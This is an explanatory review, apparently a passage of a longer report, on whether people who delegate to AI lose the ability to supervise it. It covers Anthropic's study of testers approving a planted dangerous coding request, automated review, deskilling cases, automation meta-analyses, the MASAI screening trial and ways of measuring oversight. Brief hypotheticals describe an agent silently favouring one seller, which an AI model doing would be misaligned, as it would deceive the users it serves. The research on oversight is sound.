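Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to find out whether people would notice a dangerous request. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous request replaced an ordinary one, though approving it had no real consequences. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automated reviewer stopped 89% of the same requests, and the testers caught only six of those it let through.

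The testers caught about 15% of the requests that the automated reviewer stopped, but only 5% of those it missed. A person checking alongside the reviewer would therefore have raised the share of requests stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers and the reviewer apparently tended to miss the same requests, which makes a person a weaker backup than would be expected from the two separate success rates.

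Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous requests early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This resembles the "approval fatigue" that Mitchell and colleagues describe, but fatigue can't be the main problem, because testers failed to refuse about five in six even early in the session. Anthropic doesn't report randomizing when each tester saw the dangerous request. If it came later for people who had clicked through more requests, the late group may have contained more of the careless testers.

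A decline within one session is a loss of attention, not of skill, and a break might reverse it. The test therefore supports the second step of the four-step claim but not the third.

The testers were working in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers working on real projects. But many real users have approved thousands of harmless requests over several months, which could make them less alert than someone new to the task. The test also doesn't show how many harmless requests people refused, so it doesn't fully measure how well they can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

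Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making automated review the default, and it sells a product that becomes more useful when people let it run for longer. Both of its interpretations suit that commercial interest. In February, it saw experienced users' automatic approvals as part of a reasonable shift in supervision, and argued against rules requiring people to approve every action. In August, it saw the high approval rate as a sign that many people were approving by reflex, and replaced most of the approval requests. The interpretations could both be true, since people may be bad at approving steps and good at watching for trouble, but Anthropic tested only how well people approve steps.

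In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of approving actions and that constant approval requests won't keep them safe, but wants more independent confirmation of how well the new system resists attacks.

Developers can probably supervise an agent better than most people who use one for everyday tasks. As Anthropic notes, software is unusually easy to test and compare before release, so a developer who approves a bad step may still catch the result. Someone whose shopping agent has bought from the wrong seller might find out only when the parcel arrives, and might never learn that a better offer existed. Everyday users may also get less practice at refusing an agent's actions. In October, Anthropic announced that, by default, most of its other apps would stop asking users on several paid plans to approve each action.

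## Surveys and case reports

Researchers can use surveys to ask people why they accepted an AI's work, and to learn about activity that leaves no log, such as checking a chatbot's advice against a textbook. But surveys depend on people describing their own thinking accurately, and the pilots and analysts in the experiments did this badly. Case reports can cover years of reliance that end in a real disruption, which experiments rarely do. However, each report describes one setting, usually chosen because something went wrong there.

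### Confidence in AI and reported critical thinking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 real tasks, such as making a picture for a school talk on hand washing or a pamphlet for diabetic patients. For each task, they said whether they had done any critical thinking. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, their own ability to do it unaided, and their ability to evaluate the AI's output.

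Respondents reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples. They reported it less often when they were more confident in the AI, and each extra point of confidence roughly halved the odds. On that estimate, someone who reports critical thinking on 75% of tasks at a middling level of confidence would report it on 60% one point higher and 43% at the top of the scale. The odds rose with respondents' confidence in themselves, by about 30% for each extra point of confidence in doing the task unaided and 36% for each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output.

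General trust in generative AI made no detectable difference once the analysis included people's confidence in it for the particular task. This looks more like deciding task by task where to pay attention than a general habit of deferring. But Lee and colleagues note that the ratings for each task may already have captured the effect of general trust.

In their written answers, 83 participants cited trust in the AI or reliance on it as a reason they didn't think critically, 55 cited the triviality of the task and 44 cited lack of time. A sales representative who had to meet a daily quota or risk being fired reported having little time to think about the results. Another 58 participants had trouble inspecting the AI's answers, for example because they didn't know the subject. Higher stakes or more time might make the sales representative check more carefully, but wouldn't help someone who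 can't tell whether a translation is right.

Eleven participants thought critical thinking wasn't part of their job. One of them used ChatGPT to write marketing pages, which another part of the team checked and rewrote. So the team was still supervising the AI, even if this participant did no critical thinking.

### Why reported effort is not measured skill

Lee and colleagues also asked how AI changed the effort of six mental activities. Participants reported less effort in 79% of the examples for understanding and organising ideas. Evaluating and checking quality, the activity closest to supervision, had the lowest share, at 55%, and participants reported *more* effort on it in about 16% of examples.

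Lee and colleagues suggest that people who report less effort may be doing as much critical thinking as before but feel supported by the AI, may be handing the thinking over to it, or may simply be doing less. They may also confuse the effort of critical thinking with the effort of the whole task. Skill also reduces effort. An experienced editor finds it easier to check a paragraph than a beginner does, and will probably catch more mistakes. Researchers would have to give AI users a checking task to find out whether they had become worse at checking.

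Confidence could also result from earlier checking. Someone who has checked 50 of a chatbot's meeting summaries and found no mistakes has good reason to read the next one less carefully. Someone else might be equally confident without having checked any. The survey didn't measure how accurate the AI's output was, so its results can't distinguish between these two people. Participants also answered only once, so the results can't show whether anyone's critical thinking declined.

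Some coverage of the survey went beyond its findings. The headline of *AI might already be warping our brains*, a Fortune article (Berger, 2025), presents judgement left "atrophied and unprepared" as a warning from the study. Lee and colleagues use those words in their introduction to summarise Bainbridge's argument about automation, not to describe anything the survey measured.

Madugula, Esteva de la Rosa and Shankar (2026) give a more precise figure in *The Dynamic Verifiable Multi-Agent Human Agentic Loyalty Loop (DVM-HALL) Model*, a paper about customer loyalty and shopping agents. They write that sustained reliance on AI recommendations has been "empirically linked" to a 34% reduction in tolerance of uncertainty. They credit this to Rehman (2026), but don't mention a sample, comparison group or way of measuring tolerance. Without those details, the figure can't be used as evidence that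 recommendations weaken anyone's judgement.

### What people would hand over to an agent

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* is a survey about tasks closer to everyday life, such as booking travel, adjusting the heating and lighting at home, and getting support when distressed. Between April and July 2026, 289 US adults who had used AI before each considered nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. For each task, they said how much they would want an AI to do if it could do the whole task.

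Participants chose "the entire amount" 15% of the time and "none" 16% of the time. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all), they wanted the most automation for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37), and the least for mental health and emotional support (1.51). Household management averaged 2.09 and work tasks 1.96. Personal finance averaged 2.07, but opinions were divided, with participants choosing to hand over the entire task in 17% of answers and none of it in 19%.

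People who had already used AI for a task had 42% higher odds of wanting a higher level of automation for it, after adjustment for factors such as trust and expected savings. Habit could explain this, but people who wanted to hand over a task may also have been more likely to try AI for it, and some may have learned from experience that AI does it well. Each extra point of trust tripled the odds, so if using AI makes people trust it more, adjusting for trust may also hide part of habit's effect.

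In the survey, how often people used language models in general was not clearly related to how much they wanted to delegate. If using AI for one task made people more willing to delegate all their other tasks, frequent users should have wanted more automation overall. The result is only weak evidence against that effect, because over half of the participants used language models at least daily, and there may have been too few light users to reveal a difference.

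Participants who worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it. Such people might keep doing certain tasks themselves for their own sake, which would protect them from the collapse of skills that Park and colleagues simulated.

### Whether the wish for a final say would survive habit

The survey's main conclusion is that people often want an AI to do much of the work while they keep control of important decisions. One participant wanted an agent to act "autonomously" but also wanted "to approve and review major changes". Another wanted an agent to find an appointment time but ask before confirming it.

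Of the written answers that the researchers could classify, only 8.8% explicitly kept review, approval or a final decision for the person, while 48% asked the AI to carry out the task itself. The 8.8% is better read as a minimum, because the question was about how the AI should do the task and many people may have assumed they would have the final say. The question also went only to people who wanted some automation, which leaves out those who wanted to keep the whole task.

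Wanting a final say over a hypothetical agent is easier than using it well after dozens of requests in a week. Most of Anthropic's testers did not refuse the planted dangerous request, although they had full authority to do so.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* opens with a fictional character, Maya, who approves four of an agent's actions with a tap before finishing her coffee. The actions include a reply to her landlord and a cheaper flight to her sister's wedding. Maya has the final say over both, but she supervises the agent only if she reads the reply and checks the flight.

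People might still want control over larger decisions. Anthropic's users were much more willing to reject plans than single requests, and the participant quoted above asked to review only "major changes". Researchers could test this by asking people how much control they want, once before they start using an agent and again six months later, and comparing both answers with how carefully they reviewed its actions.

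### Professionals' fears and experts' forecasts

In a 2026 survey of US health workers, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians were worried about losing skills through reliance on AI. Their worry may come from experience at work or from news about studies such as the one at the Polish clinics. It could also help prevent the loss, if worried doctors make a point of practising without AI. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how much skill anyone is losing.

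In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI, including the loss of human agency. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, see those of their peers and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds in late 2025.

The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause catastrophic harm within five years, assuming practical safeguards were in place. Their average estimate was above 5% for every risk, but above 10% for only five, including AI-enabled weapons and extreme concentration of power. Loss of human agency was not one of the five, so its average was between 5% and 10%.

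Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The scale is hard to apply to a gradual loss of agency. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democratic norms. It isn't clear when the effects of millions of people delegating small decisions would be that severe. The experts' agreement isn't independent evidence for the four-step claim, since they may have relied on the same theories and experiments.

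Across all the risks, the experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, but assigned most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to AI developers, governments and other governing bodies. This view treats the driver with the navigation app mainly as someone to protect, even though the driver is also the only person overseeing the app.

### Accountants who lost their software

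*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm in northern Europe whose staff relied on a program for seven years and then lost it. The program handled fixed assets, such as buildings, cars and machinery, which lose value over time. The country's tax and accounting rules treat this loss differently, so accountants have to track the difference for years. If errors build up, their source is hard to find. An official of the national association of accounting firms said that, in principle, every accountant should be able to do this work.

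In 2008, the firm introduced the program, which calculated the figures, kept up with changes in the law and produced reports ready for the tax office. In 2015, managers decided to simplify the firm's IT by moving everything to one general system, which had no functions designed for fixed assets. The accountants had to return to spreadsheets and found they had forgotten how to do much of the work.

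Rinta-Kahila and colleagues discovered this by accident in 2016, while interviewing staff about automation in general. Three experienced accountants said they were struggling without the program. The researchers eventually held 25 interviews with 16 people, including managers at the company that made the program.

The proposed mechanism starts with a burdensome task. People can make it easier by practising until they are good at it, or by handing it to software, which helps immediately. When the software keeps working, they become complacent and stop following how the work is done, updating their knowledge and checking the results. Without these habits, their skill fades, the task becomes harder for them, and they have more reason to rely on the software. While the software is available, they and their managers may not notice the loss.

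The interviews contain examples of each change. The program could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. One recalled not paying attention during internal training because the software already handled the rules. Another copied the program's suggested replies when the tax office asked questions. The accountants also sent reports to the tax office without checking them, although they were legally responsible for the contents.

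The firm had taken precautions, including making one accountant responsible for keeping colleagues' knowledge up to date, but that person left soon after the managers decided to drop the program. These accountants had explanations, training and legal responsibility, which gave them more support and more reason to stay alert than someone using a recommender at home, yet they still stopped checking.

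For the four-step claim, the case is evidence that people stop checking and later can't do the work unaided. It doesn't show that they missed errors, because by their account the program worked so well that, as one of them said, "There was no danger." Relying on it may have been sensible and caused problems only when managers took the program away.

The case also involves both deskilling and failure to learn. One accountant had long experience of fixed assets before the firm introduced the program. Two others joined the department around the time the program arrived, and never learned the finer points as thoroughly as the first had.

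Nobody tested the accountants' skills before or after the program, so the evidence is mostly their recollections. Some of their difficulty would have arisen even without a loss of skill, because the same work takes longer in a spreadsheet. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues later showed their model to other professional accountants, who found it relevant to their work. This supports the model's usefulness to practitioners but not its causal claims.

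The loss was at least partly reversible. The accountants relearned the work by doing it, and one said that checking tax figures by hand was "painstaking" but made the whole process clearer. Relearning can still harm other people. UQ SchoolsNet's *AI and skillsets* (2024), a University of Queensland article about the research, reports that the firm's clients suffered significant disruption.

An earlier paper by the same group, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), also describes a firm that stopped using fixed-asset software. It appears to be the same firm, so the two papers should probably count as one case.

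### Navigation accidents and selection on bad outcomes

Accidents are more relevant to whether people notice bad recommendations than sudden losses of software, which are unusual in everyday life and which people can often manage. Researchers can collect news reports of drivers who followed a navigation system into danger, for example down a flooded road, and look for what the incidents have in common. Such reports can establish that people sometimes trust an app over what they can see through the windscreen. Following the app in such a case would be an error of commission, with serious consequences that an online experiment can't ethically reproduce.

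Accident reports leave out drivers who received the same instruction from an app and ignored it. If an app sends 1,000 drivers towards a flooded road and 999 turn back, the newspaper will report on the one who didn't. The report would look much the same if only 500 had turned back and another 499 had got through safely. Accident reports therefore can't show how often people catch an app's mistakes.

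Case reports also can't show whether regular use of a navigation app makes drivers more careless unless researchers know how often each group drives with the app. In an invented example, daily users have 80 of 100 accidents on app-guided trips but make 90% of those trips. They have fewer than half as many accidents per trip as occasional users, even though they have most of the accidents.

The accounting study is limited in a similar way, because its case was selected for its bad outcome. If another firm dropped its software and the staff coped, researchers would have little reason to notice. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues also point out that firms may not want researchers to study lost skills, because the findings could damage the firms' reputation. Published cases may therefore overstate how often withdrawing software causes trouble, while missing many firms whose staff have lost skills. These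 biases work in opposite directions and nobody knows their size, so we can't tell from one firm how common the problem is.

Even a well-documented accident may involve no loss of skill. A tourist who follows an app down a dangerous track never knew the local roads, so the app can't have weakened that knowledge. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite reports of people getting lost when their navigation fails, but, as in the GPS studies, those people may already have been poor navigators. Aviation cases are stronger because investigators usually have flight recordings and pilots' training records. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite research that links fatal crashes to pilots' inability to respond when automation failed. But flights on which the crew recovered safely are still much less likely to receive a detailed investigation.

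Navigation companies could supply data missing from news reports. When a road closes before the map is updated, an app sends many drivers towards it, and its records show who turned off early, who turned back at the barrier and who drove on. Comparing new and long-standing users on the same road would show whether long-standing users follow bad directions further, although the company would also need to know which drivers already knew the area.

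## Does delegation free attention for higher-level control?

The main argument against the four-step claim is that people who delegate routine work have more attention left for supervising it. The theory of delegation as a division of labour depends on this. It makes three predictions that researchers can test separately:

1. Delegation lowers a person's workload.
2. The person uses the spare capacity to supervise.
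3. Supervision improves as a result.

Reducing people's workload doesn't guarantee better supervision, since they may spend the freed attention on something else. Most of the evidence in favour of delegation concerns workload or the quality of the finished work, and few studies measure whether people supervise better.

### Saving one list to learn another

In experiments published in 2015 by the psychologists Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone, people studied a list of words in a computer file, then either saved the file or closed it without saving. They then studied a second list, and remembered more of it when they had saved the first. Storm's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, is that saving "acts as a form of offloading", so people stop holding the saved words in mind and have more capacity for new ones.

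Stone and Storm, in *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning*, also varied how reliable the computer was and how long the lists were. Saving didn't help when people couldn't count on the computer to keep the file, or when the first list was too short to interfere with the second. Both results fit Storm's explanation.

The effect has held up in later work. Fellers and Storm found it even when people saved only some of the items (*The saving enhanced memory effect can be observed when only a subset*, 2024). In follow-ups listed in Loterre, a database of scientific terms, a separate group, Runge, Frings and colleagues, used brain recordings to look for similarities between saving a list and being told to forget it. If saving works partly by letting people forget, it frees capacity, but people lose the knowledge they would need to notice that the saved material was wrong.

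A 2016 review by Risko and Gilbert describes a similar trade-off across research on cognitive offloading. As Margondai and colleagues summarise it, offloading improves performance on the immediate task but reduces people's unaided memory and skill for whatever they offload. People also often misjudge their own abilities when deciding what to offload. The evidence for the loss of memory and skill also has gaps. Parts of a well-known 2011 study, which reported that people remember information less well when they expect to be able to look it up, have repeatedly failed to replicate.

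These experiments are close to everyday life, since most people save files and write shopping lists. But a saved file comes back unchanged, so people don't need to supervise it as they would a recommender, which can be wrong. Participants were also given a second list to learn, so they didn't choose how to use their spare capacity. The results therefore support the prediction about workload but don't show what people do with spare capacity when the choice is theirs.

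Supervising can be hard work. In partly automated cars, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some earlier studies found about the same workload as in manual driving. Other studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on.

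### What pilots think about while the automation flies

Casner and Schooler's *Thoughts in Flight* (2014) directly tested how people use spare capacity. Eighteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator into New York's Kennedy airport. They had to cross two points at set altitudes, and one of those points at a set speed as well. They could let the flight computer plan and manage the whole descent, or use a lower level of automation and work out for themselves when to start descending.

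Every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilot whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more broadly (such as planning ahead), or something unrelated, such as dinner. The table shows how the 144 answers varied with the level of automation, whether the pilot was on course to meet the next target, and whether either pilot was operating the automation's controls at that moment.

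| Situation | Answers | Task at hand | Flight more broadly | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less automation | 24 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| More automation | 120 | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Missing the target | 28 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Meeting the target | 116 | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Operating the controls | 43 | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| Not operating the controls | 101 | 24% | 52% | 25% |

With more automation, pilots thought less about the immediate task and more about the rest of the flight. This supports the division-of-labour theory and resembles how users of coding agents reject many plans but approve nearly every step. Pilots' minds wandered when the flight was going well, at either level of automation, and did not wander more with more automation.

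The comparison between levels is weak, though. Only 24 answers came from pilots using less automation, and pilots chose the level themselves. A pilot who expects air traffic control to change its instructions may prefer the lower level, and would have more immediate work to think about at either level. Casner and Schooler say some of the broader thoughts may have been about getting the automation to work as intended. They also didn't test how much the pilots knew about their situation, so the study can't show whether the extra planning made anyone a better supervisor.

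The pilots seem to have paid attention when they could see they needed to. This is sensible when trouble is visible, but it works less well for errors that look like normal operation. If a shopping agent begins to favour one seller, the parcel still arrives on time, so the user has no cue to pay closer attention.

Casner and Schooler think their figures understate mind wandering on real flights, because the simulated arrival was short and demanding and the pilots knew someone was evaluating them. In another study by the same two researchers, described by UC Santa Barbara, pilots reported unrelated thoughts up to 50% of the time when nothing interrupted them. Both these thoughts and other flying tasks, such as talking to air traffic control, often led the pilots to miss events, so using the spare time for work didn't protect their monitoring either.

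A small prompt may be enough to redirect attention. Casner and Schooler cite a 2006 study by Casner on pilots whose advanced navigation equipment seemed to make them less aware of their location. Even perfunctory conversation between the pilots about where they were and where they were going reversed this loss. A driver and a passenger could easily have the same kind of conversation.

### When the automation fails

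Failures show most clearly whether delegation improves supervision. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a 2020 reply to critics by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments comparing degrees of automation (DOA). Tasks run in stages from gathering information to carrying out an action, and a system has a higher degree of automation if it covers later stages or does more of the work within a stage. The "lumberjack effect", named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, is the prediction that more automation improves results while it works and worsens them when it fails.

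The original experiments rarely reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by measured result, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means the result rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell with every increase.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
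|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |

These correlations describe how consistently each measure changed, but not by how much. Even workload did not always fall. With more automation, it was lower in six experiments, no different in four and higher in two.

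If people used their spare capacity to supervise, their awareness should have risen. It fell in five experiments, stayed the same in four and rose in two. Awareness is the most relevant measure for everyday recommenders because it includes whether people missed the automation's errors or followed its wrong advice, as well as direct tests of what they knew. Performance after a breakdown is less relevant at home, where people seldom have to take over suddenly.

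The trade-off was sharpest when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. A navigation app, for example, crosses this boundary when it picks the route instead of only showing traffic on a map. In the six experiments that crossed it, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with performance while the system worked and −0.90 after it broke down. The proposed reason is that people who choose an action themselves stay aware of the situation.

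The −0.90 figure is less reliable than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the team behind the meta-analysis ran both. The proposed location of the boundary is therefore plausible, but little data supports it. Most of the 18 experiments tested students, and only three tested experts in realistic simulations.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. More automation increased the crews' awareness and did not measurably harm their handling of failures, but it did not change their workload as expected. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that designers should be cautious about applying findings from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

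Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant stuck, while the automation that helped crews carry out procedures kept working. That help could easily make people better at managing a fault in the plant, but this doesn't show whether they would notice if the automation itself failed. To test awareness, the experimenters asked crews which readings mattered, which an experienced operator might know without knowing their current values. The experiment also had only eight crews in each condition, and the operators' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how far the lumberjack effect applies to real work.

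In everyday life, too, people can easily confuse failures that a tool helps them handle with failures of the tool itself. A driver with a good navigation app may deal better with a closed road, because the app finds another route and the driver can concentrate on traffic. This real benefit of delegation doesn't show that the driver would notice if the app began choosing bad routes.

Another way to test the claim is to compare a person and an AI working together with each working alone. If delegation made people good supervisors, they should catch enough of the AI's errors for the pair to do better than either alone. Margondai and colleagues report that pairs often do worse than the better of the two alone, although the largest meta-analysis mostly covers older and simpler systems.

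### Better breast screening with 44% fewer readings

The strongest favourable evidence comes from MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial mentioned earlier. Sweden normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) compared this with a system in which an AI first scored each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each that scored 10, roughly a tenth of all examinations.

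The radiologists could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists were instructed to reveal these marks only at the end of the reading. For the riskiest 1%, they were supposed to call the woman back for more tests unless the AI's finding was obviously wrong.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last screening. The table combines the two reports.

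| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

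The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, without a significant rise in false alarms. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the results make an increase of more than about 18% unlikely. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). Even so, the trial is strong evidence that people can hand over much of a task and get a better result.

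The Swedish trial provides less evidence about spare attention. Hernström and colleagues counted readings, and neither report covers what the radiologists did with the time saved. That time was also modest. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) found that Norwegian radiologists averaged 41 seconds per reading. At that speed, the 48,444 readings saved in Sweden would have taken about 550 hours, or 34 hours for each of the trial's 16 radiologists over 20 months.

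Hovda and colleagues estimate that halving the number of screen readings in Norway would free only 4.5% of radiologists' total working time. If the AI also raised the share of women called back from 3.2% to 5.5%, a jump not seen in the Swedish trial, the extra examinations would take more time than the AI had saved.

Detection may have improved because the AI pointed out cancers that radiologists would have missed, or because it directed the second reading to the women at highest risk. Radiologists may also have looked more carefully because they had fewer images to read. Only the last explanation involves spare attention, and the trial can't separate them.

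### What the mammography trial leaves untested

MASAI did not test whether radiologists can catch the AI's failures. The software failed to analyse 342 examinations, which then received standard care, but a missing score is easy to notice. It would be harder to notice if an update made the AI give low scores to one type of cancer. One radiologist, instead of two, would then read those examinations and would have to spot the cancer despite a reassuring score and no marks on the image.

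The interval cancers include those that both the AI and the radiologists missed, so they show that the combination was safe with this version of the software. To find out how the radiologists would cope with a worse version, researchers would have to plant errors or wait for the software to go wrong.

The trial is also a poor test of deskilling, because the same 16 radiologists read for both groups. Before each session they rolled a die to decide whether to use the AI, so they kept practising without it about half the time. If using the AI had weakened their unaided reading, the standard group's results would have been worse, and the AI would have looked better by comparison.

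A rough check shows no clear sign of this. According to Sánchez, among the first 80,033 participants across both groups, those who had standard reading had 5.1 cancers detected per 1,000 women. Subtracting these early participants from the final totals leaves about 4.5 per 1,000 among the roughly 13,000 women who had standard reading later. With so few cancers, a drop of that size could easily be due to chance.

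It may have helped the radiologists stay alert that they regularly practised without the AI and looked at the images before seeing its marks. Most recommenders show their suggestion before users have judged for themselves, and few people set aside days to choose without them.

The idea of giving most attention to the riskiest cases does carry over to everyday delegation. Someone could check only a shopping agent's purchases above a certain price and let it reorder washing powder without review. One advantage of a price limit over an AI's risk score is that the person, rather than the agent, decides what to check.

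### Better Go players and more work to check

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied professional players of the board game Go. After programs stronger than any human appeared, players made better decisions and tried new moves more often. The study measured the quality of a move by comparing it with a strong program's choice.

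This is evidence against a general decline in skill, but it isn't really about delegation. Players can study with a program between games, but they have to choose their own moves in a tournament. They learn from the program, as the support agents seem to have learned from their tool. Because the study also used a program to judge the moves, it can't show whether players became better at noticing when a program is wrong. Other changes in how professionals train could also have affected the comparison over time.

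Delegation could also create more checking work than it frees time for, as extra call-backs would in breast screening. Suppose a scientist has three ideas a week and needs four hours to test each one. An AI tool then saves the scientist seven hours a week but doubles the number of ideas to six. Testing the three extra ideas would take 12 hours, five more than the tool saves, so the scientist would have to leave some ideas untested or test each one less thoroughly.

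The scientist would at least notice the backlog, because ideas need testing before publication. Everyday users rarely have to check anything before accepting it. If a shopping agent makes twice as many purchases, the extra ones arrive whether or not anyone has examined them.

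## How to measure the capacity to supervise

Researchers need a good measure of supervision to find out whether delegation weakens it. The *override rate*, the share of an AI's recommendations that people reject or change, is the easiest figure to collect because the software usually records it, but it is also one of the hardest to interpret.

### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is still catching an AI's errors. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer overrides 80 of the wrong ones and nothing else. The override rate is 8%. A year later, the reviewer overrides only 40 recommendations in 1,000, or 4%. This could be because the AI now makes only 50 errors and the reviewer still catches 80% of them, or because the AI still makes 100 errors and the reviewer, who has stopped reading closely, misses 60.

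ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI*, a guide for organisations, treats an override rate consistently below 5% as a possible sign of rubber-stamping. It recommends comparing the rate with a baseline from the AI's first deployment, when reviewers were more vigilant. This comparison can show that the rate has fallen, but not why. High rates are ambiguous too. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. They may have been rejecting useless alerts, which is good supervision, or dismissing alerts indiscriminately because there were so many.

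Everyday products have the same problem. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a proposal for evaluating AI home search, treats regular overrides as a sign of a healthy product. Its main warning sign is a buyer who accepts most recommendations and ignores the explanations. But a buyer whose search tool has learned their taste would behave the same way.

*Adoption Telemetry* (2026) lists override accuracy beside the override rate as a core indicator of well-calibrated trust. If that means the share of overrides that were right, a reviewer who rejects only the most blatant of 100 errors gets a perfect score. The errors people accept matter more, and finding them requires rechecking accepted outputs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends auditing a sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies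 record whether people found each defect during review, after it, or only once the output was in use. These records cover real errors but leave out those nobody finds.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest also tracking how long reviews take. If review times fall while approvals stay constant, or don't rise when an agent's work becomes more complex, the reviewer's attention may be fading. But the reviewer may also have become quicker with experience, so short review times are a reason to test the reviewer but don't by themselves show a weaker ability to supervise.

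### Measuring appropriate reliance

Researchers can learn more by recording a person's answer before the advice, the advice itself and the person's final answer. The informative cases are those in which the person and the AI disagree at first. Two figures summarise them:

- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the right answer.
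- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the right answer.

For example, someone who keeps 8 of 20 right answers against wrong advice scores 0.4 on relative self-reliance, and someone who accepts 20 of 25 good corrections scores 0.8 on relative AI reliance. A person who always follows the AI scores 0 and 1, and a person who never does scores 1 and 0. Only someone who can tell good advice from bad can score close to 1 on both. *Explain To Decide* (2023) points out that counting how often people follow correct advice doesn't measure this ability, because they may have reached the same answer independently. It also describes a study in which explanations affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance, which is the closer measure of oversight.

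Published results are hard to compare because researchers define appropriate reliance differently. Suppose the person and the AI are both wrong at first, but the person ends up right. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows that this is appropriate reliance under one common definition, beneficial under-reliance under another, and not scored under a third. Some studies also measure only one kind of mistake. If a study measures only over-reliance, someone who rejects every AI recommendation will get a perfect score. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counted 13 studies that measured over-reliance and eight that measured under-reliance.

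Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's recommendation changes the behaviour being measured. It is a form of cognitive forcing, which reduces over-reliance, so people will probably supervise better in the test than they do when the recommendation appears first.

### Unaided skill and confidence

A withdrawal test measures how well people do a task alone, which may differ from how well they notice AI errors. Giving the same people a withdrawal test and a seeded-error test on the same task would address a central disagreement about delegation, which is whether supervisors need the skill they delegate. If those who did the task best alone also caught the most AI errors, that would suggest they do. If the two scores were barely related, losing the skill might matter less. As the colonoscopy studies showed, a withdrawal test also needs a comparison group and more than one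 test date to separate lost skill from other changes.

People also need to know how well they are supervising. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures this by subtracting the number of answers a person got right from the number they thought they got right. A reviewer who believes they caught 18 of 20 errors but caught 11 has overestimated by seven. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and became more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate, so a company that only surveyed its users would have thought they were catching more errors.

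Someone who correctly guesses that they missed five errors in 20 may still be unable to tell which of their answers were wrong. Researchers should therefore ask for a confidence rating with each answer and check whether people are right more often when they are more confident.

### False bombs in real luggage

Airports have the most established seeded-error test, called *threat image projection*. While security screeners examine X-rays of passengers' bags, software occasionally inserts an image of a bomb, gun or knife. A screener who reports it learns at once that it was fake, then examines the bag again without it. The test also keeps screeners alert, since people are more likely to overlook things they rarely see.

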